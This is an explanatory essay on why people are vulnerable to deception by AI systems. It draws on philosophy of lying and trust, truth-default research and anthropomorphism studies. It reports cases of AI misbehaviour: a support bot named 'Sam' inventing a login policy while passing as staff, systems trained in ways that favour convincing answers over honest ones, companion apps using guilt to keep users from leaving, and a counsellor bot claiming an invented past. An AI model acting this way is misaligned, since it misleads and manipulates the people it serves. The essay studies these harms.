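# Why people worry about being deceived by AI systems, and what makes them vulnerable to it

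## What deception is, and how trust makes it possible

To deceive someone is to cause them to hold a false belief. A deceiver can use false words, true words that mislead, silence, or appearance alone. Until recently, people could assume that a fluent, relevant reply to a question was written by a person. Chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, now write emails, take phone calls and handle complaints, often under a human first name. People form beliefs based on what they read and hear, and they worry about AI deception because those beliefs can easily be wrong and it is hard for the person who holds them to notice.

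In April 2025, programmers using Cursor, an AI coding assistant from Anysphere, found that switching computers logged them out. When they wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, according to the magazine Fortune. The technology site eWeek quoted the reply, which described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Anysphere had no such policy, and Sam was a bot that had made it up. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

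Anyone who believed the email acquired a false belief about the world, that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription. They probably also had a false belief about the speaker, since a support email from "Sam" looks like an employee wrote it. And they were wrong about what the speaker's owner wanted, because they thought Anysphere had decided to limit each customer to one device, and it had not. That supposed decision may have angered people more than the logouts did.

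These errors can occur separately. Slashdot's *AI Now Helps Manage 16% of America's Apartments* quotes a reporter who arrived with a fiancé to view a flat and asked for "Grace P", the leasing agent who had emailed them. Grace P was the building's AI assistant. The appointment and the building were real, and the couple were wrong only about who had been writing to them. Leading someone to believe that a machine is a person is identity deception; when the machine poses as a particular person, such as a relative or an employer, it is impersonation. People can also be wrong about a system's aims without either kind of deception. For example, a shopping assistant could say that it is an AI system and list correct prices, while the customer wrongly assumes that it ranks products by quality when it ranks them by the seller's margin.

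### Lying, misleading and manipulating

Lying is narrower than deceiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional account, on which lying is telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, though he deceived nobody about the hiding place. Someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith does not lie. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but an attempt to deceive is deception only if it causes a false belief.

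Much deception involves no lie. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went out with him last night. Philosophers call a true statement meant to mislead a palter. Someone who isn't a police officer can also deceive without stating anything, by wearing a police uniform, and a person can deceive by saying something true in a fake accent. If bots can palter, a support bot that answered "are you a person?" with "I'm on the customer care team" would be paltering.

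Silence is harder to classify. Suppose a company knows that customers take its bot for an employee and does not correct them. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count allowing a false belief to continue as deception. They also count keeping a person from learning something true, but critics object that ignorance is not the same as false belief. If I hide a newspaper from you so that you don't learn about an earthquake, you still believe nothing false about it. This objection does little to help the company, because its customers falsely believe that the bot is an employee.

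To manipulate someone is to steer their choices by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses, with or without a false belief. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposals into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and all of them have trouble with ordinary cases. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum equate manipulation with hidden influence, which fits subliminal advertising but not a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Trickery accounts treat deception as the kind of manipulation that induces a faulty belief, while other kinds induce misplaced guilt or fear. These accounts also fail to cover nagging. Pressure accounts do cover it, but they leave out the con artist. Joel Rudinow combined trickery and pressure,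 proposing that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two methods have in common.

For AI systems, a definition of manipulation that doesn't require false belief is probably more useful, even if it is less tidy. A companion chatbot, which a company offers as a friend or partner, might make a user feel guilty for ending a conversation, and it could do this without saying anything false.

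### The dispute over intention

One dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", doesn't require intent. On this definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives. So does Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and leaves him expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that deception can be inadvertent, but many others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Philosophers who hold this view use the broader word "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

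The traditional definition of deception is awkward to apply to machines because people disagree about whether a chatbot intends or believes anything. Until they settle this, nobody can say whether a chatbot has ever deceived anyone in the traditional sense, even if it has left many people with false beliefs.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues of AI systems that learned to mislead people, defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. Under this definition, a system deceives when it regularly behaves in ways that tend to produce false beliefs because it was optimised for something besides accuracy, such as winning a game, pleasing the user or imitating human text. Park and colleagues think the relevant question for reducing risk is whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive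 in a human.

They also argue that current systems may have beliefs and goals. Their case rests on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in a system, not because of what the system is made of. If attributing a goal to a program best explains and predicts what it does, that is some evidence that the program has that goal. Other theories of mind are stricter and require inner representations of a particular kind. But this definition of deception does not depend on which theory is right. Even a critic who holds that language models only predict the next word, without understanding, can check whether the predictions regularly leave readers with false beliefs.

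Sam's login policy can be treated as an honest error, since nobody wanted customers to believe in a rule that did not exist. Engineers call it hallucination or confabulation when a system produces a plausible statement with no basis in fact. The bot deceived its readers under the dictionary definition, much as a stopped clock would, but not under the traditional definition, because there was no intention behind the falsehood.

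The philosopher Thomas Carson considered a looser definition, on which the deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as he doesn't believe it is true. On this definition, Michael deceives Gertrude if he has no idea what state a bridge is in but convinces her that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. Michael's indifference to the facts looks much like a chatbot's, but Carson still requires the deceiver to cause the belief intentionally, which again excludes the bot. The definition might still cover the bot's operator. A company that knows its bot often invents answers, and offers it to customers who will believe them, is closer to Michael than to someone who made an innocent mistake.

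Park and colleagues distinguish confabulation from the learned deception they study, so an isolated invention falls outside their definition as well. The boundary is blurry, though, because their own examples of deception include language models that repeat common misconceptions after learning to imitate human writing. They also observe that fine-tuning, a later stage of training that often uses ratings of a model's answers, can favour plausible and convincing answers over honest ones. An invented policy could result from this. To find out, someone would have to go through many of the bot's replies, not just one email, and see whether the false ones occur mostly where they serve an outcome that training rewarded, such as satisfying a customer enough to end the complaint.

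Which definition is better depends on what it is used for. Anyone deciding whom to blame has to consider intention. A regulator or company deciding whether to let a system talk to the public mostly needs to know how often it leaves people with false beliefs, and what it gains by doing so. The two definitions can also apply to different parts of one message. If someone at Anysphere chose the name Sam so that customers would take the bot for an employee, that person deceived them on the traditional definition, whether or not the claim about the login policy was also deception.

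### Trust and reliance

The email could mislead people only because they were ready to trust it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and she counted indifference as well as malice. Trusting people means leaving them an opportunity to do harm while being confident that they will not take it. Accepting this vulnerability need not involve a decision. Baier explained in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) that trust need not begin with a voluntary act, and that the truster need not have the possibility of betrayal in mind. Someone reading a support email, for example, is unlikely to have considered whether to trust it.

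Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the role of good will. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, which makes betrayal possible, whereas someone who relies only on another's habits or fear can be disappointed but not betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. People can also keep relying on others after trust has gone. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may still have to buy there, counting on new security guards to frighten poisoners off.

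It seems to follow that nobody can trust a machine. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, concluded that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, things that have wills. If a shelf gives way and a vase breaks, the owner may be disappointed but has no grounds to feel betrayed. On this view, the same is true of someone misled by a chatbot.

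The objection concerns what it makes sense to trust, and people do not settle that before they start trusting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* separates trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. People can therefore trust something that is not trustworthy. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Ms Song, the head of EliseAI, whose virtual assistants answer tenants' messages and calls. She says that tenants turn up at the leasing office and ask for Elise by name, and that some have texted the bot to meet for coffee. She has a product to sell, and a few anecdotes do not show how common this is, but these tenants seem to expect something like good will from a program that, on Baier's account, may have none.

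Other users may be trusting the people who run the machine. Jones understood "having a will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, so customers could trust Anysphere even if they could not, strictly speaking, trust its bot. Katherine Hawley reaches a similar conclusion by basing trust on commitment rather than good will. Baier's critics had pointed out that we trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well, and that a swindler depends on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. On Hawley's account, someone whose colleague always brings too much lunch can rely on the leftovers, but has grounds to feel betrayed only if the colleague has in some way undertaken to bring them. A company that invites questions about its own product has arguably undertaken to answer them correctly. Whatever they thought of Sam, customers who received an invented rule could fairly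 feel let down by Anysphere.

Part of this disagreement is about what "trust" means. Paul Faulkner, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. Predictive trust is relying on something and believing that things will go as expected, and a person can have it in a satnav. In affective trust, one also expects the other party to be dependable because they ought to be. Giving a bot a human name can encourage people to trust it affectively when they might have trusted it only predictively if they had known it was a bot.

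All of these accounts start from dependence. Almost any plan, from a holiday to a medical treatment, uses more information than one person could gather and verify. Baier observed that we let others near the things we value because we need their help in looking after them, and that this also puts them in a position to do harm. Similarly, a Cursor user who wanted to know the login policy had to ask Cursor, and whoever or whatever answered could get it wrong or make it up. Checking everything wouldn't solve this, because someone who could easily verify the answer would hardly have needed to ask. Beyond a certain point, checking also takes the place of trust, as when a person asks a friend to drive straight home and then follows the car to make sure. So people mostly take what they hear as honest unless something makes them suspicious, and this allows whoever informs them to mislead them.

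## Why people believe by default and rarely detect lies

The communication researcher Timothy Levine built truth-default theory around people's habit of believing what they are told. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that the habit is mostly good, because communication could not function without it and because people are honest unless they have a reason not to be. The habit also means that the occasional liar usually goes undetected.

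### The default and its triggers

A person in the truth-default state accepts a statement without considering whether it might be a lie. Researchers rely on this default when they use confederates, assistants who pose as ordinary participants in an experiment. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) puts real participants' accuracy at detecting confederates near zero. It doesn't occur to them that another participant might be an assistant.

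People stop believing by default when something makes them think about deception, such as a warning from someone else, an obvious motive to lie, or a claim that contradicts what they already know. Being asked to rate a stranger's honesty in an experiment can have the same effect. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, noted that people in typical experiments seldom judge honesty unless the researcher prompts them, and suggested that having a personal stake might be a natural prompt. Most experiments on lie detection do prompt people, so they measure how well people judge when they are already thinking about deception, which they aren't for most of what they hear in daily life.

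After a trigger, a listener who judges quickly and intuitively relies mainly on demeanour, the overall impression of confidence, warmth or nervousness that a speaker gives. Almost everyone correctly judges people whose demeanour matches their honesty, but misjudges smooth liars and honest people who come across as awkward. Slower judgments depend more on what the speaker said. A listener who knows the subject can ask whether the story is plausible and fits the known facts, but one who knows nothing about it will do little better than guess.

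Suspicion does not make people much better at detecting lies. When Levine and Steve McCornack warned participants that they might hear lies, the participants became less trusting but still leaned towards belief. Levine reports that suspicious people catch more lies but also doubt more truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. In a 2020 study by Mariëlle Stel and colleagues, participants who had been made distrustful rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. Levine doubts this result because the participants relied on nearly useless signs, such as averted eyes and hand movements, which should produce random errors rather than consistently reversed judgments. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, maintained that distrust had made people less accurate about both truths and lies.

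Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* describes a "probing effect", in which people are more likely to believe an answer if they first hear someone question the speaker, even when the answer is identical. Merely hearing the questioning doesn't make people better at detecting lies, though well-chosen questions can.

### How often people catch a lie

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 research documents, in which 24,483 people judged messages from 4,435 speakers. They left out studies in which the judges received training, had aids such as polygraph records, or already knew the speaker. In a typical study, 41 people each judged one message from each of 16 strangers, and a typical message lasted 52 seconds.

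In studies of lie detection, people classified 54% of messages correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61.3% of the truths but only 47.6% of the lies, which is slightly worse than guessing. They did better on truths because they were biased towards believing the messages. In most of these studies, exactly half the messages were true, but participants judged about 57% to be true.

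The results were also very consistent. Fewer than one in seven groups averaged above 60% accuracy, and the best group reached 73%. Bond and DePaulo later studied individual judges and found that the highest score was about 75%, no better than the luckiest guesser could expect, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

Bond and DePaulo found that people have some ability to detect lies. The difference between how people judged truths and how they judged lies was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists have measured. People also did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see. But the signal is too weak for anyone to rely on when judging a single message.

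People may miss lies partly because they look for the wrong signs. They expect liars to fidget, avoid eye contact and look ashamed. Bond and DePaulo traced this stereotype to a double standard in which people see their own lies as small and practical but other people's as wicked, and so expect a liar to look tormented. Most liars feel little guilt about a minor lie, so they don't match the stereotype, while an honest person who is desperate to be believed may match it well.

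However, Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, argue that people miss lies mainly because the signs of lying are weak. They found that people rely more on the more informative signs, which suggests that people's instincts are reasonable but liars' behaviour reveals little. Levine agrees that behaviour reveals little. He thinks accuracy is slightly above chance because a few people lie very badly, while most lie well enough to go undetected.

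If this is right, training people to watch more closely will not help them much, and the 54% figure depends as much on how liars behave as on how well judges detect lies.

### Accuracy depends on how many messages are honest

Testing people on equal numbers of truths and lies makes the results easy to score, but it makes lying far more common than it is in ordinary life. Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed a simple formula for what happens to accuracy when the proportions change:

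accuracy = p × T + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the share of messages that are honest (the base rate of honesty), T is the share of truths that people accept, and L is the share of lies that they reject. With Bond and DePaulo's figures and half the messages honest, accuracy is 0.5 × 61.3% + 0.5 × 47.6%, or about 54%. If 90% are honest, accuracy is 0.9 × 61.3% + 0.1 × 47.6%, or about 60%.

The judges in the second calculation are no better at catching lies than those in the first. They score higher because they hear more truths, which they identify more accurately than lies. If they hear 1,000 messages, 900 of them honest, they will catch about 48 of the 100 lies. They will also wrongly reject about 348 honest messages, so nearly nine out of ten of their accusations will be false.

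Someone who believed all 1,000 messages would be right 900 times. On these figures, believing everything is more accurate than judging each message whenever more than about 55% of messages are honest. This is a strong argument for believing by default, at least for people who can judge only by a stranger's words and manner.

The calculation assumes that T and L stay the same as p changes, which may not hold if people notice they are hearing more lies. But experiments have supported the basic prediction. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, both for people who took part in the conversation and those who only watched.

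Real conversations seem to be mostly honest. Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) examined 116,366 lies that 632 people told over 91 days, or about two lies per person per day. Lies made up 7% of their communication, and almost 90% were white lies. A few prolific liars told most of the lies, while about three-quarters of the participants consistently lied very little. Anyone who believed everything this group said would have been right about 93% of the time. That figure wouldn't apply to an inbox full of messages from strangers, who could be honest much less often.

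### When it is worth checking

Being right 93% of the time is not good enough if the other 7% is ruinous. Whether to believe or check also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let h be the loss from believing a lie and c the cost of a reliable check. Someone who believes a message without checking loses h if it is a lie, and this happens with probability 1 − p, so the average loss is (1 − p) × h. Someone who checks pays c every time. Believing is therefore better when

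(1 − p) × h < c

which is the same as p > 1 − c/h.

Suppose believing a lie would cost $1,000 and checking a message costs $5. Believing without checking then makes sense only if more than 99.5% of such messages are honest (1 − 5/1,000 = 0.995). These numbers are illustrative, but they show that when a lot is at stake, lies must be very rare before it makes sense to skip the check. An accounts clerk might receive 99 genuine requests to change a supplier's bank details for every fraudulent one. With the same costs, she should still phone the supplier every time, because the call costs $5 and the average loss from not phoning is $10.

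If 93% of messages are honest, a $5 check is worthwhile only when believing a lie would cost more than about $71. Most of what people hear, such as a colleague's account of her weekend or a friend's praise for a haircut, would do far less harm than that if it were false. Asking a friend for proof can also damage the friendship. Levine reaches the same conclusion without the calculation, arguing that it is better to trust people where most are honest and being fooled does little harm, and to be suspicious where deception is common or very damaging.

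The rule assumes that people have a reliable check and some idea of p, but they often have neither. It also treats checking as a choice, although someone in the truth-default state does not notice that they have one. Each time a request proves genuine, the clerk learns that her phone call was a waste of time, so she may stop calling before the fraudulent request arrives. A habit that suited one base rate can also persist after the rate changes, for example if lying becomes easier.

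### Are people gullible?

Philosophers argued about the habit of believing others long before psychologists tested it. John Locke thought that other people's opinions, even true ones, do not add to our knowledge. Thomas Reid disagreed in 1764. He held that God had given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes modern versions of Reid's view. One argument is that a shared language could not have developed unless most statements in it were true. Tyler Burge concludes that people are entitled to accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to.

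These philosophers mainly asked what people are entitled to believe. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested what people actually do. They told participants they would learn words in Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". After each sentence, a signal indicated whether it was true or false. Sometimes the researchers distracted participants as they took in the signal. Later, the participants saw the sentences again and had to say which were true.

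Gilbert proposed that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if at all. If so, distraction should interfere with the rejection but not the acceptance. When participants were distracted from learning that a sentence was false, they did tend to remember it as true. If people could understand a sentence without taking any view of it, the distraction should have left them unsure whether it was true.

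Sperber and colleagues think the result has more to do with the sentences than with belief in general. Nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to try to remember it. If they had to guess later, "true" was the natural guess, because someone had bothered to assert the sentence. Uri Hasson and two colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father." Learning that this is false suggests a good deal about Patrick. With statements like this, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

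Hasson's finding is a serious problem for the claim that people automatically believe whatever they understand. It is less of a problem for Levine's theory, even though Levine drew on Gilbert's work. In both experiments, a signal marked which statements were false, and the test was whether participants would retain that information. Liars give no such signal, so someone who can remember being told that Patrick is a bad father may still never wonder whether the person praising him is lying.

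### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues argue that people avoid being fooled by using a set of mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which assess whether a source and its claims deserve belief. They reason that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect on listeners and will often do best by saying whatever produces it, true or false. If listeners had no defence against this, listening would eventually do them more harm than good, and they would stop. People communicate constantly, so they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

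Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance in conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians walk among strangers without hesitation, trusting one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going and look out for anyone distracted or aggressive. Most of this watching is unconscious and doesn't spoil the walk, and people pay more attention when the situation calls for it. They can trust each other in the street largely because everyone is watching. Sperber and colleagues think conversation works the same way, and they describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself.

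One objection to any theory of default trust is that if people become critical only when circumstances call for it, they already need some vigilance to notice those circumstances. Sperber and colleagues suggest that two processes may run at the same time whenever someone speaks. One works out what the message would mean for the listener if it were true, and the other assesses whether to trust it. The second process can fail if the listener has too little information or is distracted.

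Levine could reply that his triggers serve this function, and that a mechanism that stays inactive until something sets it off is hard to tell apart from a default. The disagreement would then be mostly about unconscious processes. It is difficult to settle by watching what people do, because both accounts predict that people will believe most ordinary statements and question some suspicious ones.

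The psychologist Chris Street offers another explanation of the bias towards belief, the adaptive lie detector account. He thinks people make an informed guess, using a good clue if they have one and otherwise relying on what they know about the situation, which is usually that most people tell the truth. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, compared their theories and found that they often predict the same behaviour. But in Street's account, people weigh the evidence in the same way whether they end up believing or disbelieving, while in Levine's they believe without weighing it and need a trigger only to disbelieve.

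The theories make different predictions about people who expect to hear lies. If belief is an informed guess, these people should lean towards disbelief. Levine says he has never seen this in his own data, even when he made participants highly suspicious. That supports his theory, though a warning in a laboratory may not change people's expectations as much as years of dealing with liars would.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues more broadly in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool, and that they more often err by rejecting true claims that conflict with what they already think. Propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and they work best when they tell people what they were already inclined to believe. Mercier also points out that people often profess beliefs without acting on them. During the 2016 American election, many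 people said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was the centre of a child abuse ring. One man went there with a gun, but almost none of the others did anything about it.

Mercier's evidence is strongest for attempts to change opinions people already hold. Much everyday deception does not require this, so people who are stubborn about politics may still be easy to mislead about things they have no opinion on. Cursor's customers probably had no view about how many devices a subscription covered, so they had no existing belief that conflicted with the invented policy. The participants who accept a confederate as one of themselves also have no earlier opinion of that person.

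### What vigilance needs

Outside the laboratory, people seldom discover lies by watching the liar. Levine reports that they usually find out later, when the liar confesses or they come across evidence that the story was false. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, therefore advises interviewers to ignore demeanour and learn about the case before asking questions. They can then ask for details they can check, and change their minds as more evidence comes in. He uses himself as an example of why demeanour misleads. He has no visual memory, so he could not describe an event he had witnessed in visual detail, and an interviewer who expected such detail might think he was lying.

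Supporters of Levine and of Sperber can agree that even careful people need a cue to suspect deception, such as a motive to lie, a contradiction, or a fact that doesn't fit. This holds whether people always monitor others at a low level or start only after a trigger. The email about Cursor's login policy gave no such cue, since a company would seem to have no reason to invent a restriction that annoys its customers. Fluent AI output can offer just as few cues. A customer who did suspect the email could have learned more by asking an employee than by rereading it.

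Forged cues can be worse than missing ones. If the accounts clerk checks each request for the supplier's logo, the right contact name and a genuine invoice number, a fraudster who has copied all three will pass, and she will be more confident than if she had not looked. Checking protects her only if she checks something the fraudster could not easily fake, such as whether the supplier confirms the request when she calls a number she already had.

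## Why people respond to machines as if they were people

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, wrote ELIZA, a program that could keep up a typed conversation in English without understanding any of it. He named it after the character in *Pygmalion* who learns to sound like a lady. Researchers still use it as a baseline when they test whether people can tell a machine from a person. Its best-known user knew it was a machine but still wanted to talk to it in private.

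### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA worked by matching patterns, as Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*. It scanned each sentence for keywords and gave priority to the highest-ranked one. Each keyword came with templates for splitting a sentence into parts and rules for building a reply from them. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the words "you" and "me" matched a template that split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule discarded the first part, kept the third, and produced "What makes you think I hate you". Any other verb in that position would have produced the same kind of reply. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed an all-purpose remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

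Weizenbaum wrote a script that made ELIZA respond like a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, crediting the program with knowledge and insight that they were supplying themselves. Weizenbaum found it very hard to convince some of them that ELIZA was not human.

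Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his accounts of her trying it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

This is a lot to conclude from an anecdote. Someone writing a diary may also want privacy without thinking the diary is listening. Weizenbaum's published conversation between ELIZA and an unnamed young woman is also an imperfect record. The Eliza Archaeology project found an earlier version in which she hopes to get along with her father, not her mother as in print, and hand-edited records suggest that someone tidied the text before publication. ELIZA's history shows that people can respond to a program as if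 it were a person, but not how many do or why.

### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford, began testing whether people treat computers like people. They took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. It often did, and they summed up the results in the phrase "computers are social actors".

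One of these experiments, which Nass published with Youngme Moon and Paul Carney in 1999, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. Each participant was tutored by a computer and took a test, and the computer then displayed a favourable assessment of its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance, some on the same computer, some on a different one, and some on paper. Those who answered on the computer that had taught them gave it better ratings than the other two groups did, although participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. If they had been sparing the programmer's feelings, it shouldn't have mattered which machine they used.

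Nass and his colleagues explained this as a kind of mindlessness, in which cues such as language and turn-taking trigger social habits before people think about what they are dealing with. Other early experiments found that people shared personal information in return when a computer shared information about itself, favoured computers on their own "team", and applied social stereotypes to computers. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) review this work in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*.

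The politeness result has not held up well. Mikael Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2002 that people were not polite to handheld computers. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment on desktop computers and reported in 2023 that she did not find the effect. She suggested that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. The effect may also never have been as large as it seemed in the early experiments. We can't tell from a failed replication decades later which explanation is right.

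Neither explanation rules out a social response to chatbots. A tutoring program gave its users few social cues, whereas a chatbot replies in ordinary language to what people write and may remember their names. But people probably don't treat chatbots exactly as they treat other people. Díaz and colleagues cite evidence that people follow distinct social scripts with AI systems. Someone may thank a chatbot and then close the window in the middle of its reply, which they would be unlikely to do to a person.

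### Who is most likely to see a person in a machine

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits or feelings to something that isn't human, depends on three factors. The first is the knowledge people have available. People know what it is like to be human, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things, and correct the interpretation only if they have better information. The second is the need to predict and explain how things behave. A computer that keeps crashing for no obvious reason is more likely to seem to have a mind of its own than one that works, because imagining that it has intentions is a way to explain the crashes. The third is the need for company, which leads lonely people to look for it in pets, gadgets and imaginary companions.

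This theory explains Heyselaar's result better than the idea that people treat all computers as social actors. Most people now know what a desktop computer does, can predict it, and don't expect it to keep them company. But few users know how a chatbot produces its answers, the same question can get different answers, and some companies sell chatbots as companions.

The theory also implies that susceptibility depends on circumstances as well as character. Children and first-time users have little technical knowledge to correct their first impressions. People who must depend on a system they can't predict have more reason to imagine intentions behind it. Someone who was recently bereaved or has just moved to a new city may be more susceptible than before. Technical knowledge doesn't make anyone immune, because on this theory it only corrects an impression people have already formed, and they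 may not bother to apply it. The research that Díaz and colleagues review suggests that anthropomorphism is largely automatic and that digital literacy alone does not prevent it.

### Does seeming human make a chatbot more trusted?

Recent experiments suggest that people who know they are dealing with AI do not always trust a chatbot more when it seems more human. Companies therefore may not be able to increase trust simply by changing a chatbot's manner.

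Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people, most of them young adults, talk to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot's replies were. These participants rated the chatbot 1.3 points more human-like on a seven-point scale when its replies were warmest than when they were least warm, while competence had no significant effect on this rating. Competence mattered much more for trust, raising it by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for warmth. For the other participants, the researchers varied empathy. Replies that seemed to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy, whereas replies that showed understanding of those feelings increased both ratings.

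Participants in that experiment saw many versions of the chatbot in one session, which probably made the differences between versions more obvious. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study closer to ordinary use. The researchers asked 52 people at a university in Singapore to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for about five minutes a day for five days, and to keep a journal for another five. Average trust in AI showed no meaningful difference between chatting (3.30 out of 5) and journaling (3.25). But after chatting, participants found AI more lifelike and rated its empathy at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 after journaling.

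Ratings of lifelikeness were 0.28 points higher after the chats and ratings of human-likeness were 0.22 points higher, but only the difference in lifelikeness was statistically significant. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may see chatbots as alive without seeing them as human. The data are too weak to support this, because the two differences are so close in size.

In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 Korean students a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure. Some saw a photograph of a woman beside its messages and others saw a faceless robot. In the first version of the session, Cure presented its advice as plain fact. In the second, it described a painful experience that someone had told it about. In the third, it claimed to have lived through the experience and been hurt by it.

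On average across both pictures, self-disclosure made no significant difference to trust. But with the woman's photograph, trust was 3.19 out of 7 when Cure disclosed nothing and 4.26 when it claimed the painful experience as its own. With the robot picture, trust was lowest when Cure made that claim, but none of the differences between versions was statistically reliable. The study was small, and Jang and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. If the result holds, an invented past can make people trust a human-looking counsellor more, even when they have been told it is an AI system. The trust questions also covered Cure's skill as a counsellor, which its story gave participants no reason to rate more highly.

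These findings depend on what the researchers meant by trust. Ho and colleagues used statements such as whether one can count on the AI to be correct, and Jang and colleagues asked about competence. These questions measure something like Faulkner's predictive trust, the kind a driver has in a satnav. They wouldn't show whether someone had also begun to expect good will from the chatbot. Ratings of empathy and closeness come nearer to measuring that expectation, and friendly or personal conversation affected them more consistently than it affected trust.

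### When users try to leave

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell this closeness, and their companies benefit when customers keep talking or pay for upgrades. Some users say goodbye to a companion before closing the app, although the software doesn't require it, and the message lets the app detect that they are about to leave.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells. About two in five replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, or suggested that the companion would suffer alone. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a photograph, or ignored the goodbye. A few described the character physically holding the user back. One of the six apps, which was built to support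 wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so they are not an unavoidable result of the technology.

The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion and said goodbye, and it replied with either a neutral farewell or one of the tactics. They were then free to leave. The most effective tactic increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times, though from a very small baseline, since people who receive an ordinary goodbye have little reason to reply. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase. Some participants kept answering out of politeness even though they felt manipulated, much as Nass would have predicted.

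The tactics could also backfire, especially when they were needy or controlling. Participants who encountered them were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. A company that measures only conversation length might not notice this until its customers had left.

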